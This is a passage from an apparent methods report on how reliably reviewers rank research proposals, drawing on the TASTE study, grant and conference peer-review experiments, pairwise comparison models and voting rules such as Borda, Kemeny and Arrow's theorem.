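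One reviewer supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons and agreed with held-out reviewers 62% of the time, which on 30 comparisons is hard to tell from chance. The other six people who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed 75% of the time on the remaining 28. So the result does not depend on one person who agreed unusually often, but it comes from only seven people.

All seven reviewers agreed more often on their confident judgements after discussion than on all their judgements before it, which is somewhat reassuring. If each reviewer's agreement rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise once in 128 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because the seven also served as held-out reviewers for one another, and most of their individual rates are based on fewer than ten comparisons.

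The 92 selected pairs are spread no more evenly across the reviewers. Three reviewers supplied the preferred answer for 79 of them, and four of the ten supplied none. The study's data come from ten people at two organisations, and mostly from a few of those people.

Baig and colleagues also collected judgements on 24 further prompts, using only four of the reviewers and proposals that took published papers as their starting point. Agreement was much lower, and they excluded these data because they thought the quality was lower. The different method may justify the exclusion, but low agreement is a poor reason to exclude data when the question is how far people agree. The extra prompts are a warning that a new panel might agree less often. In another part of the project, reviewers compared proposals of about 500 words, some written by humans, without a discussion or confidence ratings. They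 agreed about half the time.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

If two reviewers are each independently right with probability *p*, their agreement rate is *a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Solving for *p*, and assuming that reviewers do at least as well as chance, gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 53% therefore implies that each reviewer is right about 62% of the time, and 68% implies 80%.

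Near 50%, however, small errors in the agreement rate produce large errors in the implied accuracy. On 328 comparisons, the interval around 53% runs from about 48% to 58%, so reviewers could be doing no better than chance or could be right as often as 70% of the time. The formula can't give an accuracy for the 42% in the medium row, since independent reviewers who are equally accurate can't agree less than half the time. Chance is the simplest explanation for the 42%, because the interval for that row just reaches 50%.

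If one reviewer is right with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose that held-out reviewers are right 62% of the time. Then even a reviewer who was always right would agree with them on only 62% of pairs. Confident reviewers in *TASTE* agreed with them on 68%, so, taking the figures at face value, the held-out reviewers must have been right on at least 68% of those pairs. The pairs that reviewers felt confident about were apparently easier for everybody.

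All of this assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a research method is fashionable but unrelated to a proposal's value, and that each reviewer prefers the proposal using it 80% of the time. Two reviewers will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, the same rate as in *TASTE*, but each will pick the better proposal only half the time. The formula still gives 80%, but that now measures how often reviewers follow the fashion. *TASTE* has no independent measure of value, so its agreement rates can't show whether reviewers are recognizing better proposals or following a fashion.

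Evidence from finished papers suggests that a criticism is not much more likely to be correct when reviewers agree on it. *TASTE* cannot check whether a reviewer's criticism was correct, but a paper's text can often settle this. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examines criticisms by pairs of committees that reviewed the same machine learning papers. Only about a third of one committee's points had even a loose match among the other's. If the committees had independently noticed the same real faults, the points both raised should have been correct more often than the rest. They were correct at almost the same rate, within 0.8 percentage points. The check is imperfect because authors sometimes added missing material after the review, which makes a fair criticism look wrong.

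An organiser can therefore learn more from reliability about the minimum error in a selection than about how well the selection is going. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) uses reliability to derive a lower bound on the rate of false positives, meaning unworthy candidates who are selected. The true rate can be higher if reviewers also share a bias.

The formula can also underestimate reviewers' accuracy. It assumes that one proposal is better for everyone, so two reviewers who value importance and tractability differently can seem inaccurate even if each applies their own standard perfectly. Baig and colleagues give such differences as the main reason for about a fifth of the disagreements they recorded.

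### Agreement on grant applications

Grant review is the closest established practice to ranking safety proposals, since reviewers judge plans before anyone has done the work. The best-known finding comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In the study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications. Reliability between reviewers was zero, with an interval from 0 to 0.14, and the result for an application seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

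Scoring was part of the trouble. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes an investigator who found that each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did this. Comparing proposals directly avoids some of this inconsistency. If a harsh reviewer gives two proposals a 1 and a 2 and a generous reviewer gives them a 4 and a 5, their scores are far apart but they agree on which is better.

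Other studies of grant review report reliability that is low but not zero. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists earlier results. In studies that had scores for all applications, good and bad, the reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.14 to 0.41.

To compare such figures with *TASTE*, we need to convert reliability into an agreement rate. If scores follow a bell curve and there are no ties, two reviewers whose scores correlate at *r* will order a random pair of proposals the same way with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π (in radians). A correlation of 0 gives 50%, 0.2 gives 56% and 0.4 gives 63%. Two grant reviewers would therefore agree on roughly 54% to 63% of pairs. The 53% in *TASTE* corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09.

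Averaging several reviewers' scores improves reliability, but it can take many reviewers. Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 good. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that, if single reviewers have typical reliability, a funder would need between 6 and 15 per application to reach that level. The same calculation for a correlation of 0.09 gives about 30. Given the uncertainty around the 53% figure, the number needed could be as low as nine, or no number might be enough.

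Choosing better reviewers may not help much either. In the Norwegian data, lasting habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. The application accounted for 24.1%, so some applications divide reviewers no matter who reads them. Over half of the variation was unexplained. The panels' average scores had reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring only small improvements.

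### Agreement at conferences

Machine learning conferences provide better evidence about whole panels. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice given a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Its reviewers judge finished papers with results, so they probably agree more than reviewers of proposals do.

In 2014, the two committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. Of the remaining 43, one committee accepted 22 and the other accepted 21. An accepted paper therefore had about a 50% chance of being rejected by a second committee.

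*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger experiment of 2021. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), and again about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. Submissions had increased more than fivefold since 2014, but decisions had not become more arbitrary.

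The NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as for the selected pairs in *TASTE*, but this shows much weaker agreement because the committees would agree more often by chance. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on 65% (0.227² + 0.773²), mostly by rejecting the same papers. For the pairs in *TASTE*, agreement by chance would be 50%.

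Many of the split decisions were close calls. When the organisers showed the responsible chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% the chairs stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Inconsistent decisions fall from 23.0% to 16.0% if a near miss by one committee and a bare pass by the other count as agreement. This suggests that many splits reflect small differences in judgement about papers near the acceptance threshold.

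According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. By the conversion above, the 2021 committees would order about 70% of random pairs the same way. Author replies and reviewer discussion barely changed the 2021 correlation, which was already 0.58 beforehand.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) finds similar results without duplicating the reviews. It uses public scores from nine years of ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate second committees, and estimates that they would reverse 20% to 25% of decisions. The method probably slightly overstates reviewers' consistency. It predicts 21.9% disagreement for NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, but the actual figure was 26.6% after Huang excluded withdrawn papers.

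*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports the single-reviewer measurement most like the one in *TASTE*. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines, a second reviewer's scores put two papers in the same order as a first reviewer's 61.0% of the time, excluding ties. The two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers, so differences in strictness lower the rate, as they do for the pairs from different prompts in *TASTE*. Agreement on those *TASTE* pairs before discussion was 49% for weak confidence, 51% for medium and 54% for strong.

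| What reviewers judged | Who is compared | Same order on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that the NIH had funded | Single reviewers | 50% (interval up to 54%) |
| Safety proposals in *TASTE*, same prompt, before discussion | Single reviewers | 53% |
| Grant applications, good and bad | Single reviewers | 54–63% |
| Papers at 46 conferences | Single reviewers | 61% |
| Papers at NeurIPS 2021 | Whole committees | 70% |

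The figures for grants and for NeurIPS are converted from correlations, so differences of two or three points mean little. Even so, agreement on safety proposals is among the lowest. Safety research may be harder to judge, but the reviewers in *TASTE* also had only six minutes per proposal and no results to assess. The similarity of the proposals may explain the low agreement as much as either of these.

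### Why agreement falls when all the proposals are good

In statistics, reliability is the variance in quality between proposals, divided by that variance plus the variance of reviewers' errors. Removing the weak proposals before review lowers reliability, an effect called restriction of range, because the remaining proposals differ less in quality while reviewers' errors stay the same size.

If quality across all applications has a variance of 1 and a reviewer's errors have a variance of 2, reliability is 1/3, and two reviewers will order about 61% of random pairs the same way. Among the best fifth of applications, quality has a variance of about 0.22, so reliability drops to 0.22/2.22, or 0.10, and the two reviewers agree on about 53% of pairs.

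Erosheva and colleagues argue that this is what happened in the NIH study. The NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which put them in roughly the top 18%. The study also had only 83 ratings, about three per application, and with so few, the usual method can estimate reliability at exactly zero when it is higher. Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 in two sets of real scores that covered both good and bad applications. When they kept only the best applications from these sets, estimates of zero became quite likely. They therefore reject the popular reading of the NIH study as proof that peer review is arbitrary, and advise against estimating reliability from top applications alone.

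A funder who has already discarded the weak proposals has to choose among the good ones, so the lower figure, zero, is the relevant one, even though it is unfair as a measure of reviewers' competence. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. An application counted as deserving funding if it scored better than 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

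Some of that contrast comes from where the cutoff lies. Two reviewers who give a weak application a 3 and a 4.5 both reject it. Two who give a strong one a 1.5 and a 2.1 are closer together, but they split because the cutoff falls between their scores. The raw scores differed more for the poorer applications.

Agreement at NeurIPS, measured against chance, also falls as selection becomes stricter. In 2021, the conference's ordinary decisions produced 35% less disagreement than random decisions would have. For the few papers that committees wanted to single out for talks or special mention, disagreement was only 8% below chance. One committee chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, though they add that choosing highlights also involves taste about what will interest a broad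 audience.

Much of the low agreement in *TASTE* could be due to restriction of range, meaning that the proposals were too similar in quality to rank reliably. One model wrote them all, and an automated process had already picked three out of every 80, partly for their resemblance to good human work. Most of the reviewers' scores (72%) were 2s or 3s. But reviewers who couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones in six minutes would also give mostly middling scores, so the scores don't show that the proposals were alike. To separate the two explanations, an organiser could mix in proposals with known defects, such as an experiment that can't answer the proposal's question. If reviewers agreed in marking these down but still split evenly over the rest, that would show that they can recognise a bad proposal and that the others were too similar for them to rank.

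## Is it better to compare proposals or to score each one alone?

Comparing proposals tends to produce a more reliable ranking than scoring each one alone, partly because reviewers use scales differently. A funder still needs some kind of score, because a ranking can't show whether even the best proposal deserves the money. Few studies have tested the two methods on research proposals, so much of the evidence comes from schools and online tasks.

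### Strict and lenient reviewers

Suppose a strict reviewer and a lenient reviewer score proposals from 1 to 5. Both read a proposal to survey how companies respond to safety failures. Only the strict reviewer reads the monitor proposal, and only the lenient one reads the confession proposal.

| Proposal | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | not read | 4 | 4 |
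| Survey | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Monitor | 3 | not read | 3 |

The averages rank the confession proposal first, because the strict reviewer never saw it, and the monitor proposal last. But the strict reviewer prefers the monitor proposal to the survey proposal, and the lenient reviewer prefers the survey proposal to the confession proposal. If both are right, the correct order is monitor, survey, confession, which is the reverse of the ranking by average.

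This is the main argument for comparison, and *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement*, an editorial on marking students' work, relies on it too.

An organiser could correct the scores instead. The lenient reviewer gave the survey proposal three points more than the strict one did, and subtracting three from the lenient scores restores the right order. This works if the lenient reviewer is equally generous to every proposal, but people's habits are often more complicated. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a reviewer whose 0.2 is equivalent to a colleague's 0.1 but whose 0.3 is equivalent to the colleague's 0.9. They also quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried adjusting for reviewers' habits and "generally found it significantly harmful". A reviewer who reads only a few papers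 gives the organiser little evidence of their habits.

Comparison works here only because both reviewers read the survey proposal. Without it, we couldn't use the reviewers' preferences to tell whether the monitor proposal or the confession proposal is better. An organiser who relies on comparisons has to make sure that shared proposals link all the reviewers' batches.

### What orderings throw away

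Wang and Shah studied the case in which reviewers have no proposal in common. They proved that scores can contain useful information beyond the order in which each reviewer puts proposals, even if reviewers' scales can be distorted in any way. Many researchers had believed that, with such distortion, only the order was useful.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two reviewers each receive one of two proposals at random. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way, as long as that reviewer would always score a better proposal higher. Neither reviewer reads both proposals, so their rankings can't identify the better one more reliably than a coin toss. Choosing the proposal with the higher score may not help. If one reviewer always scores above the other, this rule picks whichever proposal the more lenient reviewer read, which is the better one half the time. Wang and Shah show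 that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, and that averaging scores from more reviewers doesn't guarantee it either.

A rule that includes some chance does. If the scores differ by *d*, it chooses the higher-scored proposal with probability

½ × (1 + *d*/(1 + *d*))

Suppose the proposals are worth 0.8 and 0.3. The strict reviewer reports a proposal's exact worth, and the lenient reviewer adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better proposal, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks the better one 80% of the time. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the rule picks the better one 33% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right about 57% of the time. It beats chance because the gap between the scores is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better proposal.

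The theorem is therefore an argument against using orderings alone. Wang and Shah extend it to longer rankings, where scores help decide between proposals that the orderings leave unresolved. But the guaranteed advantage can be tiny. In a simulation where both reviewers scored perfectly, the rule was right only about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. A funder using the rule would also have to tell some applicants that they lost by chance to a proposal with a lower score.

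Wang and Shah also assume that each reviewer's comparisons always match that reviewer's scores, so the theorem can't show whether people judge more accurately when they compare proposals than when they score each one alone.

### Do people judge better when they compare?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, some of whom gave a number for each item while the others chose between pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices. People who compared made fewer errors and finished faster in all seven tasks, including these four:

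| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Rating taglines is the task most like judging proposals, since neither has a right answer, and it showed the smallest advantage for comparing. For taglines, "error" means the share of answers on which people disagreed. Tied scores counted as half an error, which made scoring look worse.

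A single comparison also contains less information than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore find that comparing items gives better final estimates only if the comparisons have low enough error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that, with enough judgements spread evenly, the choice of method depends on the error level of each method and the range of quality among the items, but not on the number of items. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, but a safety funder doesn't have proposals whose quality is already known.

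In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023) report the largest direct test on research proposals, which they describe as one of the first. They analysed 3,156 applications to a Canadian health research programme. Reviewers graded each application on several criteria, which produced a score and a provisional ranking. The reviewers then adjusted the ranking and broke any ties. Each application's final result was its average percentile across its reviewers' rankings.

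| What reviewers judged | Reliability of scores | Reliability of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| The research programme | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Only the best third of applicants reached the second stage, so ranking helped most where the applications were probably most similar. By the conversion in the previous section, two reviewers would agree on the order of about 58% of random pairs of research programmes when using scores, and about 62% when using ranks.

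Tamblyn and colleagues think breaking ties helped. At the second stage, three-quarters of reviewers had at least one tie to break, and ties involved 28% of the average reviewer's applications. But converting each reviewer's order into percentiles also removes differences in strictness between reviewers, even if they never reconsider their scores. The study compares the raw scores only with the final percentiles, so it can't separate the two effects. If the conversion explains most of the gain, a funder could get most of the benefit by converting ordinary scores, without asking anyone to rank.

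Percentiles introduce their own error, because a reviewer who happens to receive ten excellent applications has to put one of them last. The study also had no measure of the applications' true quality, so it couldn't check validity. Reviewers scored the applications before ranking them, so the study tested ranking as an addition to scoring. Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that this led them to underestimate ranking's benefit.

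AI safety has no comparable test. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues worked out reviewers' preferences from the scores, not from the orderings.

### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in the 1920s how to build a scale from comparisons. He assumed that each item has a true position on the scale but looks a little better or worse each time someone judges it. People choose whichever item looks better at that moment. Their choices split more evenly when two items are close together on the scale, so the split can be used to estimate how far apart the items are.

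Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 has a simpler formula. Each proposal *i* has a strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a reviewer prefers it to proposal *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A proposal with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same 75%, because only the ratio matters. A third proposal with strength 9 should beat the one with strength 3 in 75% of comparisons and the one with strength 1 in 90%.

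Real choices rarely fit so neatly. Suppose reviewers make 20 comparisons of each pair among the monitor, survey and confession proposals, and the results are these:

| Pair | Actual result | Result the model expects |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor against survey | 15–5 | 13.6–6.4 |
| Survey against confession | 15–5 | 13.6–6.4 |
| Monitor against confession | 15–5 | 16.4–3.6 |

A computer fits the model by finding strengths that make each proposal's expected wins equal its actual wins, which here are 30, 20 and 10. The strengths come out at about 4.5 for monitor, 2.1 for survey and 1 for confession. They don't reproduce any single result exactly, but they put all three proposals on one scale.

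Education researchers use the same method to mark work that is hard to score. In an example from *Comparative judgement in education research*, a teacher sees two pieces of writing and says which is better. The researchers collect many choices from several teachers and fit the model to them to give every piece a score. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores, which need only simpler arithmetic, were less reliable and valid than the model's in only about a fifth of cases.

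The model assumes that all reviewers are judging the same quality. If half of them care about importance and the other half about tractability, two very different proposals may each win half their comparisons. The model will then give them equal scores, although no reviewer thinks they are equal.

### How many comparisons are needed

Comparing every pair of the 74 proposals in the Anthropic Fellows Program's selection round would take 2,701 comparisons. If reviewers spent six minutes on each proposal, as in *TASTE*, and reread both proposals for every comparison, they would need about 540 hours. An organiser can instead choose pairs at random until each proposal has appeared in ten pairs, which takes 370 comparisons, or 74 hours.

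Ordering whole batches takes even less time. If 37 reviewers each read ten proposals and put them in order, every proposal gets five readings. The reading takes 37 hours in total, and the orderings yield 1,665 pairwise preferences. These contain less information than 1,665 separate comparisons, because misreading one proposal can affect nine preferences.

In educational assessment, reaching a reliability of 0.70 has typically taken 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 has taken 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies analysed 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) and concluded that ten per item are generally enough. They also recommend aiming for 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7 on the standard measure, scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the final scores reflects real differences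 rather than error. The main alternative measure is to split the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices, and see how closely the two scales match.

Ten comparisons would probably be far too few for safety proposals. When proposals are close in quality, *k* comparisons fix a proposal's position, measured as the logarithm of its strength, with an error variance of about 4/*k*. If two reviewers agree on only 53% of pairs, as in *TASTE*, the model implies that the true positions have a variance of only about 0.12. Reliability is then roughly

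0.12 / (0.12 + 4/*k*)

Ten comparisons per proposal give 0.23, and reaching 0.7 takes nearly 80. In a list of 74, that is more than the 73 needed to compare each proposal once with every other. The calculation is rough and the 53% is uncertain, but the result suggests a funder can't expect a reliable full ranking of similar proposals at a reasonable cost.

Adaptive pairing is meant to make each comparison more informative. A comparison between proposals with strengths 9 and 1 usually has a predictable result and provides only about a third as much information as one between equals. The organiser therefore starts with random pairs, estimates the strengths, and then mostly pairs proposals that seem close in strength. Barber, in *Five go marking an exam question*, likens this to a Swiss-system chess tournament and says it typically takes 9 to 12 rounds. Supporters have claimed reliabilities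 above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking.

Bramley disputed these figures. His simulations, summarised in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, show that adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability, producing values above 0.8 even from random data. Suppose all the proposals are equally good and reviewers choose by coin toss. Some proposals win their first few comparisons by luck, so the computer rates them as strong and pairs them with other lucky winners. They then win about half the time, which keeps their ratings high because their opponents are also rated as strong. Since they seldom meet the early losers, the error persists. The estimated strengths spread out, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences in quality.

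*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* is sympathetic to the method but accepts that Bramley found a problem in the adaptive part. An organiser can still use adaptive pairing, for example to concentrate on proposals near the funding cutoff, but should check the result by running the process separately with two groups of reviewers and comparing the rankings.

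### What comparison loses

Comparisons alone don't show a funder whether any proposal is good enough, so Gallo, Pearce and colleagues want to keep scores as well (*A new approach to grant review assessments*, 2023). The NIH avoids the problem by telling its reviewers to judge each application against the criteria and not to compare applications.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the proposals are. In an example from Gallo and colleagues, sixteen reviewers all rank one proposal above another, but each reviewer gives the two the same score, which suggests that they are practically tied. The Bradley–Terry model does not solve this problem. It estimates the gap between two proposals from how often reviewers disagree about which is better, so a small advantage that every reviewer notices will look very large.

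Reviewers may also have to choose between proposals that they consider equal, and choosing at random only adds noise. An organiser can let them declare a tie and count it as half a win for each proposal. But forbidding ties is sometimes reasonable. Tamblyn and colleagues' reviewers had to break ties, and their final rankings agreed more than their scores did, so some of the tied applications may have differed in ways that the grades were too coarse to show. Reviewers may also have broken ties in favour of the more famous applicant.

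Many of these problems disappear if reviewers both score the proposals and rank them. A reviewer's scores and ranking can conflict without either being a mistake. A reviewer might give a theory proposal a 4 because it is good for theory, give an experiment a 3 because it is ordinary for an experiment, and still prefer to fund the experiment.

Gallo and colleagues describe a real panel that both scored and compared proposals in 2020. Twelve reviewers considered 28 biomedical proposals, and all but one of them scored most of the list from 1 (best) to 5. After the discussion, once scores were final, reviewers also listed the six proposals they most wanted to fund. The organisers chose six because they expected to fund about three and wanted to cover the proposals just below the cutoff. Ten reviewers submitted lists, which together named only 11 proposals. Listing six took far less work than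 ordering all 28, and it concentrated the extra effort on proposals that had a chance of being funded.

Adding the lists, using the Mallows–Binomial statistical model, broke two ties further down but left the same four proposals at the top. It had a larger effect on how certain the order seemed. The top two proposals had average scores of about 1.46 and 1.50. Using the scores alone, Gallo and colleagues calculated a 99.7% probability that the leader belonged in first place, which seems far too high for a gap of 0.04 points. With the lists included, the probability fell to 58%. The top three proposals were still almost certain to belong in the top three, so a funder with three grants could rely on the result, but a funder with only one would have had good reason to review the leading proposals again.

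## How are reviewers' judgements combined into one ranking?

Different aggregation rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Suppose five reviewers rank three proposals. A is the monitor proposal, B is the confession proposal, and C is a cheaper version of B with fewer tests. Three reviewers rank them A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A because they doubt that the monitor project will ever reach a theorem.

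### Majority, Borda and Kemeny

Majority comparison takes the proposals two at a time. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so the ranking is A, B, C. A proposal that beats every rival in this way is called a Condorcet winner.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred to give points for each place, here 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins.

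For every possible order, Kemeny's rule counts how many times a reviewer ranked a pair of proposals the other way round, and it picks the order with the fewest such disagreements. The order A, B, C has four disagreements, because two reviewers put both B and C above A. The order B, A, C has five and B, C, A has six, so A comes first again.

A loses under Borda only because C is on the list, although a supporter of Borda could point out that two of the five reviewers put A last and nobody puts B last. Without C, A would get 3 points and B would get 2. Every reviewer ranks C below B, yet including C doubles the number of points that A loses to B on the two ballots that put A last. An applicant who knew that the panel used Borda points could submit a weak copy of a proposal to help the original win.

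The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the dispute between Borda's and Condorcet's supporters as unsettled. Felsenthal (2010) compared 17 procedures for electing one candidate and thought the most desirable were Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats. A funder usually needs several winners, so this recommendation only partly applies.

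Research funders use Borda's method more often than they mention it by name. For example, the Canadian programme that averaged applicants' percentiles was using a form of it. When reviewers compare every pair of proposals equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same order as Borda points, because both then rank proposals by total wins.

Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification. Suppose one order is correct, reviewers make random mistakes, and each additional pair of proposals in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. Kemeny's order is then the best guess at the correct one. The drawback is that finding it takes a lot of computation, since 18 proposals have about 6.4 quadrillion possible orders.

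### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Comparing proposals in pairs by majority vote sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Suppose three reviewers rank proposals A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Whichever proposal the panel puts first, two of the three reviewers prefer the same alternative.

If the chair tries to settle this with two successive votes, the proposal left out of the first vote wins. If the panel starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore choose the winner. Borda and Kemeny don't help here, because all three proposals get 3 points under Borda, and three different orders tie under Kemeny with four disagreements each.

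Three reviewers who ordered three proposals at random would produce a cycle one time in 18. A list of 74 proposals contains 64,824 groups of three, so random orderings of the whole list would produce about 3,600 cycles. Real reviewers should produce fewer, but those in *TASTE* agreed with one another only slightly more often than random orderings would.

Kemeny's rule can break a cycle whose majorities differ in size. Suppose four reviewers rank three proposals A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority, C over A, and produces the ranking A, B, C. But if B's author withdraws it, C moves ahead of A, even though no reviewer has changed their ranking of the two.

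The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that the reviewers might submit.
- It always produces an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every reviewer prefers one proposal to another, so does the group.
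- The group's order of two proposals depends only on how reviewers order those two.
- No single reviewer's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more proposals and at least two reviewers, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority comparison can produce cycles. Borda's and Kemeny's rules break the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A panel can still produce a useful ranking. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets can be combined without a problem. The organiser must choose which condition to give up, and should do so before seeing the rankings, because choosing the rule afterwards can amount to choosing the winner. Independence is often the easiest condition to give up. The organiser can check whether giving it up affects a particular decision by removing each proposal near the cutoff in turn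 and applying the rule again.

Arrow assumed that people submit only orderings. If they submit absolute scores, averaging them can satisfy independence, because a proposal's average doesn't depend on which other proposals are on the list. But an average makes sense only if one reviewer's 4 means roughly the same as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless, and they are risky for proposals too, because some reviewers are stricter than others.

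### Means and medians

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, give an example of two papers with four reviewers each. One paper's scores are 8, 8, 3 and 8, and the other's are 8, 8, 9 and 8. The means are 6.75 and 8.25, but both medians are 8. Barceló and colleagues think a rule for combining scores should be able to separate two such papers.

The median ignores the one reviewer's 3. This helps if she misread the paper, but it is a mistake if only she noticed that the experiment can't answer its question, because then her score mattered most.

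The median gives reviewers less reason to exaggerate than the mean does. Suppose three reviewers think a proposal deserves 2, 3 and 5. The mean is 3.33, and the first reviewer can lower it to 3, closer to her own opinion, by reporting 1 instead of 2. The median is 3 in both cases.

Barceló and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If a rule's results never jump when a score changes slightly, the rule can't have all three of these properties: it returns the common score when all reviewers agree, it ranks one proposal above another whenever every reviewer scores it at least as high and at least one scores it higher, and no reviewer can gain by misreporting. The median therefore suits a panel whose members may have friends or rivals among the applicants. The mean is better for a small panel with no such interests, where the funder needs the information in every score.

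### Joining scores and rankings

The Mallows–Binomial model, which Gallo and colleagues used for their panel of 28 proposals, combines scores with rankings. Pearce and Erosheva introduced it in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) as the first statistical model to use both without converting one into the other.

The model gives each proposal a quality *p* between 0 and 1, where lower is better. On a scale with steps numbered from 0 to *M*, the proposal's expected score is *Mp*. The binomial part of the model assumes that actual scores vary around this value like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is *p*. For example, a scale from 1.0 to 5.0 in tenths has 40 steps, so a proposal with a quality of 0.25 has an expected score 10 steps above 1.0, or 2.0.

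The Mallows part covers the rankings. Putting the qualities in order gives a consensus ranking, and the probability that a reviewer submits a particular ranking is proportional to

e^(−*θd*)

Here *d* is the number of pairs on which that ranking differs from the consensus, and *θ* measures how strongly the reviewers agree. If *θ* is close to 0, all rankings are almost equally likely. In a panel that Pearce and Erosheva analysed, *θ* was about 0.53, so each additional differing pair made a ranking about 41% less likely.

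A computer searches for the qualities and the *θ* that together make all the scores and rankings most probable. Its output is the qualities, the consensus ranking and *θ*. With the rankings alone, the best fit would be Kemeny's order. The scores add information about how far apart the proposals are and cover proposals that no reviewer ranked.

Pearce and Erosheva estimate the uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. They draw a new panel at random from the real reviewers, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then fit the model again and record each proposal's place. They repeat this 200 times, and the middle 90% of a proposal's places form its interval. *On the validity of bootstrap uncertainty estimates in the Mallows-Binomial model* (2022) shows that the method is sound when there are enough reviewers, which is only moderately reassuring for a panel of nine.

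The panel with a *θ* of 0.53 had nine members. They discussed 18 biomedical proposals and scored them openly, and most then privately listed their six favourites. The top two proposals each had an interval from first to second place, so the panel clearly separated them from the rest but not from each other. The proposal in 13th place had an interval from 7th to 17th.

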